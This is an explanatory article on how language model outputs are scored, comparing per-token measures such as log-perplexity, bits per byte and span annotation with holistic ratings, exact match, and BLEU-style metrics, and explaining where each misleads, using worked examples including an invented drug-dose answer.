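# Per-token and holistic scoring of language model outputs: what each reveals and where each misleads

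## Tokens, spans and whole responses as units of scoring

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People who build or buy one measure the quality of its text in two broad ways. Local scoring rates parts of a text and combines the ratings into one number. Holistic scoring gives a whole response a single judgement, such as a mark out of 100 or a vote for one answer over another.

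A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and predicts. It is often a whole word, and sometimes a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. A separate program called the tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A span is a marked stretch of text inside a response, from one token to several sentences long. An atomic claim is a short statement that an annotator takes from a response and can check on its own. The sentence "Anna Keller, a chemist born in Graz, won the prize in 1987" contains three atomic claims.

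Many local scores also need a reference, which is a text that the testers take as correct and compare with the output. Every local score needs an aggregation rule to turn the scores of the parts into one number. The rule may take the mean, a weighted sum or the lowest score. If right claims score 1 and wrong claims score 0, a response with nine right claims and one wrong claim has a mean of 0.9 and a lowest score of 0.

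### Two meanings of "per-token"

Researchers use the phrase "per-token scoring" for two different activities. In one, a tester feeds the model a fixed text and records, at every position, the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The model writes nothing, and the score measures how well it predicts the text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) discusses a current example, in which OpenAI ran 13 of its models over one fixed dataset of its own code that it had held out for testing.

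In the other activity, the model writes and an annotator judges the output by marking parts of it. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) defines each mark as a span's start and end, a category from a fixed list and, optionally, a reason. One of its examples is a faulty translation from German, "The quick brown fox jump over the lazy fox". An annotator marks "jump" for its grammar and the second "fox" because the German word there means "dog".

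A prediction test gives every token a number without a judge, so testing a million tokens takes only computing time. Marking a response requires someone who knows what the text should have said, and most tokens in a decent response get no mark.

*Ask a Local* (2025) uses word probabilities to find faulty spans in answers that may contain hallucinations (statements the model made up). It measures how surprising each word is to several specialised models and looks for places where their values diverge. Raw values differ too much from model to model to compare directly, so the method rescales each model's values by its values on the question, which nobody expects to contain a hallucination.

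### Log-perplexity

The standard score for a predictor follows from the chain rule of probability. The probability of a whole text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second token given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on:

$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

This product shrinks fast as a text gets longer, so testers take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. They then flip the sign and divide by the number of tokens:

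$$\text{log-perplexity}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Lower values are better, and zero would mean the model gave every token a probability of 1. The quantity is also called cross-entropy loss, or just loss, and its exponential is perplexity.

Take the text "Water boils at 100 degrees" and a tokenizer that makes five tokens of it. The probabilities here are invented.

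| Token | Probability given what came before | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| boils | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| at | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| degrees | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The last column adds up to 8.05. Dividing by the five tokens gives a log-perplexity of 1.61 and a perplexity of 5, so on average the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among five equally likely tokens. Nearly half of the total comes from "Water", which no model could have guessed without context. Part of any log-perplexity comes from the unpredictability of the text itself and would remain even with a perfect predictor.

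At each position the model receives the true preceding tokens, even if it would have written something else. If it gave a higher probability to "90" than to "100", it still gets "100" as the context for predicting "degrees". A mistake therefore worsens the score at its own position but does not enter the context for later predictions, whereas a mistake made while generating text stays in the context.

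Token probabilities also determine how well text can be compressed. A compression program that uses a model's predictions can store a token of probability *p* in about −log₂ *p* bits, so better prediction means a smaller file. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats predictor and compressor as equivalent for this reason. But Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks. It also usually describes a model that hasn't finished training. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches a model to solve problems and behave as an assistant.

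### Different tokenizers and bits per byte

Suppose a second model's tokenizer splits "100" into three digits, so the text now has seven tokens, and suppose this model gives the whole text exactly the same probability as the first one did. The total is still 8.05, but the tester divides it by seven, and log-perplexity falls from 1.61 to 1.15. The second model looks much better because its perplexity is about 3.2 instead of 5, even though it predicted the text equally well.

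The usual remedy is to divide by something that belongs to the text. A byte is a unit of computer storage, and a plain English letter, digit or space takes one. Bits per byte is the total cost in bits divided by the number of bytes. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, give a form that starts from the per-token value:

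$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}}\times\frac{\text{log-perplexity}}{\ln 2}$$

"Water boils at 100 degrees" has 26 bytes, and both models score 0.45 bits per byte, as they should. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (Choe, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2019) bases the conversion on the idea that a test text contains the same amount of information however one splits it.

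Bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, although many papers call it independent. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this using untrained models that give every entry in the vocabulary the same probability. If a score were independent of the tokenizer, all such models would tie. Their log-perplexity instead rises with vocabulary size, from 6.9 for 1,000 entries to 11.5 for 100,000. Their bits per byte also differs, because a larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects do not cancel out. On English web text, a vocabulary of about 24,000 gives the best bits per byte for an untrained model.

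The head start comes from how people build tokenizers. The common method, byte pair encoding, turns frequent strings into single tokens, so even blind guessing over the vocabulary favours ordinary text. No formula will remove the problem entirely. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that a metric cannot at once give its best score only to the true distribution of text, give equal scores to systems that make equal predictions, and give all untrained models the same score. Equal scores for equal predictions mean that the metric depends only on predictions, and a unique best score means that it must score different predictions differently. Two untrained models with different tokenizers generally make different predictions, so the metric must give them different scores.

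Bits per byte does not give untrained models equal scores, but it keeps the other two properties. It is a fair way to compare how many bits systems need to encode a text, but a poor guide to much else when tokenizers vary. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared bits per byte with scores on four benchmarks of grammar, mathematics and programming, using models that shared a 24-layer design and had trained on the same documents in the same order, but with 85 different tokenizers. The strongest correlation, on school mathematics problems, was −0.30, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores.

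Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) note in *Paloma* that frequent strings can dominate both perplexity and bits per byte, hiding differences on rarer strings. The tokenizer problem still comes up in practice. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) passes on a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, though nobody has shown that the chart has this error.

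### One judgement of the whole response

Holistic scoring has three common forms. A rating places the response on a scale, usually 0 to 100 in direct assessment. A pass/fail verdict records only whether the response meets some standard. A preference records which of two responses is better, but not whether either is good. A judge may rate accuracy and style separately, but these ratings are still holistic because each covers the whole response.

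Kasner and colleagues accept that single scores make systems easy to rank, but they find such scores too crude for finer judgements. They consider marked spans easier to explain and act on. A developer can tell what to fix from a marked word but not from a score of 62.

Annotators may score the same text differently, and inter-annotator agreement is how closely their scores match. The simplest measure is the share of cases in which they agree, but some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two annotators each pass 70 of the same 100 responses and give the same verdict on 80. By chance alone, they would agree on 58 on average. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (80 − 58) / (100 − 58), or about 0.52.

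Kappa does not suit spans, because it requires a fixed list of items to judge and annotators choose their own spans. Kasner and colleagues use character overlap, among other measures. If one annotator marks "fox" and another marks "the lazy fox", the overlap covers all of the shorter span and a quarter of the longer one. The harmonic mean of those two shares, an average that stays close to the smaller value, is only 0.4, even though both annotators found the same mistake.

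### A wrong dose and a missing warning

Suppose a user asks how an adult should take velmorin, an invented painkiller, and a model answers:

> Adults take 200 mg of velmorin twice a day with food. It usually works within an hour.

The reference reads:

> Adults take 20 mg of velmorin twice a day with food. It usually works within an hour. Never combine it with alcohol.

The answer has a dose ten times too high and omits a warning. The table gives four scores for the answer as written, for two versions with one error fixed in each, and for the fully corrected version, which is identical to the reference.

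| Score | As written | Dose corrected | Warning added | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-perplexity (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Word overlap (higher is better) | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Marked error spans (lower is better) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pharmacist's rating, 0 to 100 | 5 | 60 | 10 | 95 |

The log-perplexities treat each word as one token and use invented probabilities. For the dose, the model gave 0.60 to "200" and 0.30 to "20". It gave 0.05 to "Never" and about 0.61 to every other word. Each repair makes the score worse because it introduces a less likely word. The missing warning does not worsen the original answer's score, since absent tokens add no terms to the sum.

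To judge the model as a predictor, testers would run it over the reference, as in the last column. That score reflects both gaps in its knowledge. A better-informed model that gave 0.90 to "20" and 0.50 to "Never" would score 0.49 instead of 0.65, but better guesses at "usually" and "hour" could bring the same improvement. In a long text, one wrong token may barely change the score. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves an extreme version of this for a wide class of language models on the task of copying a string of bits. If a model copies some endless string correctly and with certainty, it copies some other strings wrongly even though its log-perplexity on them approaches zero as they get longer.

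Word overlap here is the harmonic mean of 16/17, the share of the answer's words that match the reference, and 16/22, the share of the reference's words that the answer matches. BLEU, from machine translation, and word error rate, from speech recognition, are similar but more elaborate comparisons. Both faults lower the overlap score, but their effect depends on word count, so adding the five-word warning raises the score more than correcting a tenfold overdose. If the answer gave the right dose but used "often" in place of "usually", it would still score 0.82.

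An annotator can mark "200 mg" as an error and add that the dose is dangerous. MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a scheme from translation, attaches a severity to each error for such cases. The missing warning is harder to mark because a span has to cover words that are in the text. Unless the guidelines give annotators another way to record omissions, the version with the corrected dose appears to have no errors. Checking atomic claims also misses the omission. Three of the answer's four claims are true as written, and all four are true once the dose is corrected, even though the warning is still missing.

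The pharmacist's rating reflects both faults and treats the one in the dose as far more serious than the one in the warning, but a developer could not tell from the number 5 alone which words to change. The rating also depends on who gives it. A patient who does not know the correct dose has no reason to rate the first version below the second, and two such patients could agree perfectly by each giving both versions 90.

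## What follows when local scores are added up

Suppose two longer answers about the drug velmorin make 20 atomic claims each. Answer A gets 19 right, but its one error is a lethal dose. Answer B gets 17 right, and its three errors are wrong dates in the drug's history. If each claim scores 1 when right and 0 when wrong, A has a mean of 0.95 and B has 0.85, so anyone who goes by the mean will choose the answer with the lethal dose.

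Scoring each answer by its worst claim instead produces a tie, because both contain a claim that scores 0. To separate them, the scores must reflect how bad each error is. The table adds a graded scale on which the lethal dose still scores 0 but a wrong date scores 0.5.

| Aggregation rule | Answer A (lethal dose) | Answer B (three wrong dates) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of right-or-wrong marks | 0.95 | 0.85 | A |
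| Lowest right-or-wrong mark | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Mean of graded marks | 0.95 | 0.925 | A |
| Lowest graded mark | 0 | 0.5 | B |

On the graded marks, the mean and the worst-part rule rank the two answers in opposite orders. The mean would rank B higher if a wrong date scored more than two thirds, because three wrong dates would then lose fewer marks in total than one lethal dose. Heavy penalties for dangerous errors have the same effect, which is the purpose of the severity weights in MQM.

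Padding can still inflate a mean. If A adds 80 true claims about the drug's chemistry, its mean rises to 0.99, although the dose is still lethal. Adding true claims doesn't change the lowest score, but that score reflects only one claim, and a single annotator error can determine it. An annotator who wrongly rejects 1% of true claims at random will reject at least one claim in 63% of answers that contain 100 claims, all true.

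Log-perplexity is also a mean. A token with probability 0.001 has a negative log-probability of 6.9, which adds 0.69 to the score of a ten-token text and 0.0007 to that of a 10,000-token text. The copying proof by Veličković and colleagues relies on this dilution. They take a long string of bits that the model copies correctly and flip one bit. In a long enough string, the flip barely alters the model's predictions, so the model writes out the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. They assume the software keeps probabilities away from zero, so the penalty for that one error has an upper limit, and dividing it by the length makes it negligible.

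They also tried this on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, with a string of zeros and the same string ending in a 1. As the strings grew, the log-perplexities of the two strings converged, while the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply. The curves were noisy, partly because Gemma sometimes predicted a line break too early.

### Exact match and sudden abilities

A verdict on the whole answer can mislead in a different way. Exact match gives an answer 1 if every token agrees with the reference and 0 otherwise. Suppose each token is right with probability *p*, whatever happens to the others. Two tokens are then both right with probability *p* × *p*, and all *L* tokens are right with probability

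$$P(\text{exact match})=p^{L}$$

For an answer of 100 tokens this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Expected wrong tokens | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

A developer who sees only the last column will see almost no change as the model's errors fall from ten to five, then a large jump as they fall from five to one.

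Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this arithmetic to challenge the popular claim that large models have "emergent" abilities, which small models lack and larger ones suddenly gain at sizes nobody could predict from the small models. They proposed that loss falls smoothly as models grow, so the probability *p* of a correct token rises smoothly. Requiring all *L* tokens to be correct raises *p* to the power *L*, which makes the smooth rise look like a jump. Counting wrong tokens, which number about *L*(1 − *p*), shows steady progress.

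They tested this on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Accuracy seemed to jump as the models grew when answers had four or five digits. The same outputs improved smoothly when scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to reach the right answer. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. Their accuracy had looked like zero because the original tests were too small to detect it.

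Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo then examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed possible emergence, and two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the abilities that another researcher had labelled emergent by hand. That share would mean more if we knew how often testers used those two metrics. In their most direct demonstration, they deliberately created "emergence" in image models, where nobody had reported it. A model that improved steadily at classifying single images seemed to gain an ability abruptly when they required it to classify several in a row without a mistake.

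So the choice of metric can create a jump. The paper says that language models may still have emergent abilities, and it does not claim that every jump comes from a metric. Most of the later dispute is about how many jumps remain when the metric is changed.

The first replies looked for jumps in continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, to test models at different points in training. It measured accuracy, the probability of the correct option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. All three stayed flat until pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes the formula that the BIG-Bench analysis used to detect jumps,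 which divides the total gain by the median step between neighbouring models. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total gain is 85 points and the median step is 10, which gives 8.5. That is too low to count as emergent, even though the last step is a jump of 70 points.

The 2023 paper recommended the Brier score as a smooth replacement for multiple-choice accuracy. A follow-up by the same team and new co-authors, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), found that switching to the Brier score does not make scores predictable. The team tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how strongly the score on each question correlated with the computing power used in training. On ARC Challenge, a science exam, about 90% of questions had a correlation above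 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the right option. Only about 40% did when the score was that option's share of the probability given to all the options. The Brier score was no better, and accuracy was worse.

Forecasting accuracy on multiple-choice questions requires forecasting the probabilities of specific wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a smaller model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and a wrong option 0.01, while a bigger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The bigger model assigns the right option twice the probability, but it scores 0 on the question where the smaller model scored 1, because it now ranks the wrong option higher.

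Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, disagree with both camps. They trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets a training run's random starting point. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, models that had learned to add longer numbers and models that had not. The share of models in the successful cluster rose gradually with size. Someone who trains only one model per size sees a jump whenever the next model lands in the successful cluster.

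To check that exact match had not created the clusters, they replaced it with the highest loss on any single token of the answer, a worst-part rule for tokens. This measure varies continuously, as an average loss does, but low losses on other tokens cannot offset a high one. The two clusters remained. They also appeared in the loss of a 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 model after the team reset its last layers 80 times and retrained it on a mix of news and exam questions.

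*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It uses tasks with a single answer token, so *L* is 1 and the exponent cannot cause a jump. The experiments covered Pythia models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. The probability of the correct token stayed very small for much of training, then rose sharply between consecutive saved copies of the model, at a different time for each seed. The jumps coincided with changes in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences a prediction. Copying the new attention patterns into the model saved just before a jump recovered most of the gain.

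A probability can look flat near zero while its logarithm climbs, so a plot of the probability alone does not prove a sudden change. But Baherwani and colleagues saw long plateaus and sharp drops in the loss itself when they trained small models on artificial bit puzzles. Each drop came when the model learned one more row of the puzzle's hidden rule. They measured jumps during training, whereas the original claims concerned jumps between models of different sizes.

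Averaging over many examples can also hide such changes. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) split the overall loss into losses for groups of similar examples and found that the smooth total had hidden breakthroughs within the groups. An all-or-nothing metric can instead show a jump when the model has not changed abruptly. By November 2026 the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concluded that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. The review treats it as an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

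### Perplexity on the tokens that matter

If a mean hides decisive tokens, testers can try averaging over those tokens alone. Fang, Wang and colleagues did this for models that read very long documents in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (2024). Developers often took low perplexity as evidence that such a model used the whole document, but perplexity hardly correlated with success on tasks that require information from much earlier in the text.

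The team first looked at LongEval, which asks a model to find a number in a long list. Most tokens in an answer, such as those that restate the question, can be predicted without the list. Perplexity on the number correlated strongly with accuracy, while perplexity on the other tokens did not correlate with it.

Ordinary documents have no marked answers, so the method finds key tokens by shortening the context. A separate evaluator model predicts each token twice, once from everything before it and once from only the last *K* tokens:

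$$\text{long-short difference}=\ln P(t_i\mid\text{full context})-\ln P(t_i\mid\text{last }K\text{ tokens})$$

In the main experiment *K* was 4,096. A token counts as key if the difference is above 2, meaning the full context makes it at least 7.4 times as likely. Its log-probability under the full context must also be above −2, a probability of about 14%, which excludes tokens that are hard to guess even with the full context. A name whose probability rises from 0.05 to 0.60 passes both tests, with a difference of 2.5. In LongEval the two conditions together separated answer tokens from the rest with 98.2% accuracy.

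Fang and colleagues then computed both kinds of perplexity on 50 long government reports and compared them with scores on three long-document benchmarks. Lower perplexity should go with higher scores, so the ideal correlation is −1.

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on all tokens | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| All tokens, with more weight on those that gain from distant text | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
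| Perplexity on key tokens only | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

Fewer than 10% of the tokens in the reports had a difference above 2, so the ordinary average was taken mostly over tokens that barely depend on distant text. When training gave more weight to tokens that gain from distant text, one model's LongEval accuracy went from 24% to 46% after 100 steps.

An 8-billion-parameter evaluator worked about as well as the original 72-billion-parameter one, but the score no longer separated good models from bad when each model chose its own key tokens. The second condition drops any token that the evaluator cannot predict, so a model that connects distant facts better than the evaluator gets no credit for the hardest cases.

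*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) doubled the amount of context and found that over 40% of tokens became easier to predict in almost all settings. This is compatible with Fang's figure, since a token can become slightly easier to predict without becoming seven times as likely, but it means that distant text helps far more than a tenth of tokens. The key-token score can also be unstable when it averages over only a few tokens. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) skips texts with fewer than ten key tokens because their scores were sometimes extremely high.

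On short texts the key-token method can do worse than plain perplexity. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tried to predict which styles of written-out reasoning work best. Ordinary perplexity reached a rank correlation of 0.82, while two key-token versions reached 0.60 and 0.62. Key tokens are chosen for a particular purpose, so there is no particular reason to expect a set chosen for long documents to work elsewhere. The dose in the velmorin answer, for example, would not count as key if the model knew it from training rather than from a distant page.

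### Probable text and good text

All of these scores assume that a higher probability for the right text is an improvement. But a model's most probable text can be far from its best. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed this in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* with GPT-2, a leading model of that year. They had GPT-2 continue web pages for up to 200 tokens by several methods and measured the perplexity of each continuation under GPT-2 itself.

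| How the text came about | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People wrote it | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Always taking the most probable token | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Searching for the most probable passage (beam search) | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Drawing tokens at random by their probabilities | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Drawing only from the most probable tokens, up to 95% of the total | 13.13 | 0.36% |

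A passage counted as a loop if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Loops continue because each repetition makes another more probable. Unrestricted random sampling avoided loops but often produced nonsense, because the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each unlikely but together are drawn fairly often. The last method, nucleus sampling, which the paper introduced, excludes those unlikely tokens, and the perplexity of its text came closest to that of human text. The sensible target for generated text was therefore the human level of perplexity rather than the lowest.

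Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so good writing keeps returning to less predictable words. Probability alone explains part of the effect. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet a typical sequence has about 60. A perfect model of the coin would therefore give its highest probability to a sequence that almost never occurs.

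This does not count against the prediction test in which every model reads the same human text, because there the tester chooses the text. But lower perplexity can select the worse model in that test too. Veličković and colleagues work this out for yes-or-no questions, under the simplification that a model is equally confident in all its answers. If it gives its chosen answer probability *c* and is right in a share *a* of cases, then

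$$\text{log-perplexity}=-a\ln c-(1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

Three invented models show what can happen:

| Model | Share of answers right | Confidence | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
| Timid | 90% | 60% | 0.55 |
| Overconfident | 90% | 99.9% | 0.69 |

The model with the most wrong answers has the best score. The overconfident model does hardly better than one that gives every answer 50%, which would also score 0.69. To match the well-calibrated model, it would have to be right about 93% of the time. Whether this ranking is a fault depends on how the model is used. Someone who just takes the model's answer should prefer either of the other two, but someone who acts on the stated probability, for example by checking only the doubtful answers, has good reason to avoid the overconfident model.

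To see how often this happens in practice, they trained a model to say whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths it had trained on, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so lower perplexity nearly always meant a more accurate model. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities. The experiment covers only one small model and one artificial task, but it suggests that perplexity is least reliable for choosing a model when the test data differ from the training data.

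*The Coverage Principle* (Chen et al., 2025) offers a theoretical reason why loss can predict later success poorly. It argues that success in later training and repeated sampling depends on coverage, roughly the probability that a model gives to good responses, because both can only build on responses the model sometimes produces. In an invented example, one model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1% on every question, while another gives it 10% on half the questions and 0.001% on the rest. Their average log-loss on the right answers is identical. With 50 attempts per question and a checker that recognises a right answer, the first model solves about 5% of the questions and the second about 50%.

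### Independent errors and real text

The reversals between means and worst parts follow from arithmetic and hold for any pattern of errors. The formula *p*<sup>*L*</sup>, however, assumes that every token has the same chance of being right and that errors at different positions are independent. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo concede in a footnote that independence is false, and use the formula as an approximation.

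The approximation can be far off when questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a model gets every token right on half the questions and 98% of tokens right on the other half. Its average is 99%, so the approximation predicts exact matches on 37% of 100-token answers. The true rate is about 57%, the average of 100% and 13%. Differences between tokens within one answer have the opposite effect, making the true rate lower than predicted. If a model always gets 90 of an answer's tokens right and has a 90% chance on each of the other ten, its average is also 99%, but it gets the whole answer right only 35% of the time.

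Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested how accuracy falls with length on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. They used about 200,000 prompts for eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list or adding long numbers, and report that the independent-error formula fits poorly. In their alternative, small inaccuracies in attention build up along the sequence, and the model makes a mistake when the total crosses a threshold. Accuracy *a* then depends on the task's length *c*, a noise rate *r* and a number *q* that roughly counts the plausible kinds of mistake. When *q* is 2, their formula simplifies to

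$$a=1-e^{-1/(rc^{2})}$$

When *r* is set so that this curve also gives 37% at length 100, it gives 84% at length 50, compared with 61% for independent errors, and 0.45% at length 1,000, compared with 0.004%. Accuracy stays high for longer than with independent errors, drops more steeply and then levels off into a longer tail. The formula fitted most of the tasks well, but it deviated systematically in some cases and failed completely in one. All the tasks use a small set of tokens, such as digits, so the result does not apply directly to prose.

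The independent-error formula also has a life outside the emergence dispute, as an argument that long outputs must fail. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that a text of *n* tokens has only *k* key tokens with a substantial error rate, while the rest are nearly safe:

$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Splitting the tokens into two groups changes little by itself. With 10 key tokens at a 1% error rate and 990 others at 0.001%, the chance of a flawless text is just under 90%, practically the same as if all 1,000 tokens had the average rate. The decay is slower because the model also assumes that the number of key tokens, *k*, grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues support their small *k* with Fang's finding that about 9% of tokens depend strongly on distant text, but if that share were constant,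 *k* would grow in proportion to length and the decay would be exponential again. They describe their model as a synthesis, and nobody has measured its three quantities together on one benchmark.

They also object that models often correct themselves, so a wrong token early on need not ruin the result. Exact match has a related weakness in prose, where many strings can be right, whereas a sum has only one correct sequence of digits. If the reference has "twice a day" and a model writes "two times a day", exact match marks the answer wrong even though it is correct.

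The copying proof assumes that the model always picks its most probable token and that its position encoding meets a technical condition, which most current methods satisfy. It does not assume independence or equal tokens. Under random sampling, the conclusion holds only while the chance of sampling a wrong token anywhere in the string stays small, which is harder to guarantee for longer strings.

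## Automatic scores tested against human opinion, from BLEU to learned metrics

Exact match rejects many good translations and summaries, so anyone who proposes another automatic score for them has to show that it agrees with human judgment. The standard test is to collect human ratings of some outputs, score the same outputs automatically, and report the correlation between the two. The correlation is 1 when they rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.

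### Word error rate and perplexity

Speech recognition had less need of such tests, because a recording has more or less one correct transcript. Word error rate takes the smallest number of substituted words (*S*), deleted words (*D*) and inserted words (*I*) that separates the output from the reference, and divides it by the number of words in the reference (*N*):

$$\text{word error rate}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

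The velmorin answer has one substitution (the dose) and five deletions (the warning) against a reference of 22 words, so its error rate is 6/22, or 27%. Every word counts equally, and an output with many extra words can score above 100%.

Developers hoped to use perplexity to predict a speech recogniser's word error rate, because perplexity can be calculated without the complete recogniser, using only the language model that helps it choose between candidate words. Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld tested this on more than thirty models in *Evaluation Metrics for Language Models* (1998). Perplexity predicted word error rate remarkably well among n-gram models, which guess each word from the few words before it, if they were trained on text from the same domain as the test. It predicted less well when other kinds of model were included. The researchers also tried measures of their own, but concluded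 that none was accurate enough to replace running the recogniser.

Klakow and Peters were more optimistic in *Testing the Correlation of Word Error Rate and Perplexity* (2002), where they found no evidence against a power law linking the two measures. Both results can hold, because perplexity may follow word error rate across many models and still rank two similar models in the wrong order. This happens partly because the recogniser can already rule out most words by their sound. A model that gets better at predicting "tablet" rather than "syrup" lowers its perplexity, but the recogniser gains little because the two words sound nothing alike.

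### How BLEU works

Translation has no single correct output, so word error rate is often too strict. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM proposed a looser comparison in *BLEU* (2002). It counts matching n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words, wherever they occur in the sentence. Take this pair:

> Reference: The nurse must give the tablet before breakfast with some water.
>
> Output: The nurse must give the tablet before the breakfast.

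The output contains "the" three times and the reference only twice, so BLEU counts two matches. Without this clipping, an output of nothing but "the" would have perfect precision. Eight of the output's nine words match, as do six of its eight two-word runs, five of its seven three-word runs and four of its six four-word runs.

BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product and here equals 0.75. Precision alone would favour very short outputs. "The nurse must give" matches the reference perfectly at all four lengths, although it is useless as a translation. A brevity penalty (BP) therefore lowers the score when the output's length *c* is below the reference's length *r*:

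$$\text{BLEU}=\text{BP}\times(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4},\qquad \text{BP}=e^{\,1-r/c}\ \text{ if } c<r,\ \text{ otherwise } 1$$

The output has 9 words and the reference has 11, so the brevity penalty is 0.80 and the final score is 0.60. The four-word fragment would score 0.17. The table shows how small changes to the full output affect its score.

| Output | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | BLEU |
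|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse must give the tablet before the breakfast | 8/9 | 6/8 | 5/7 | 4/6 | 0.60 |
| Breakfast the the nurse must give the tablet before | 8/9 | 6/8 | 5/7 | 4/6 | 0.60 |
| The nurse must give the tablet **after** the breakfast | 7/9 | 5/8 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 0.49 |
| The nurse must **administer** the tablet before the breakfast | 7/9 | 4/8 | 2/7 | 0/6 | 0 |

The second version is scrambled but keeps every matching run intact, so its score doesn't drop. The third reverses the instruction and still scores far higher than the fourth, whose only new word, "administer", is a correct synonym. That word falls in the middle of a long matching run and breaks every four-word match. The four-word precision is therefore zero, which makes BLEU's geometric mean of the precisions zero too. BLEU avoids most such zeros by pooling the counts from a whole test set before it computes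 the precisions. People who apply it to single sentences usually add a small constant to the counts to avoid them.

Two later metrics changed BLEU's formula. ROUGE, which Lin introduced for summaries in 2004, divides the number of matching n-grams by the number in the reference, so it measures how much of the reference the output covers. On single words, it gives "after" and "administer" the same score, 7/11. METEOR, by Banerjee and Lavie (2005), also matches words that share a stem or are listed as synonyms. It gives recall nine times the weight of precision and lowers the score when the matching words are scattered or out of order, so it would penalize the scrambled sentence.

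### Ranking systems and judging sentences

Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU on five sets of English translations from Chinese, three by commercial programs and two by people. Ten native English speakers and ten native Chinese speakers rated translations of 50 sentences on a scale of 1 to 5. BLEU's correlation with the average ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers.

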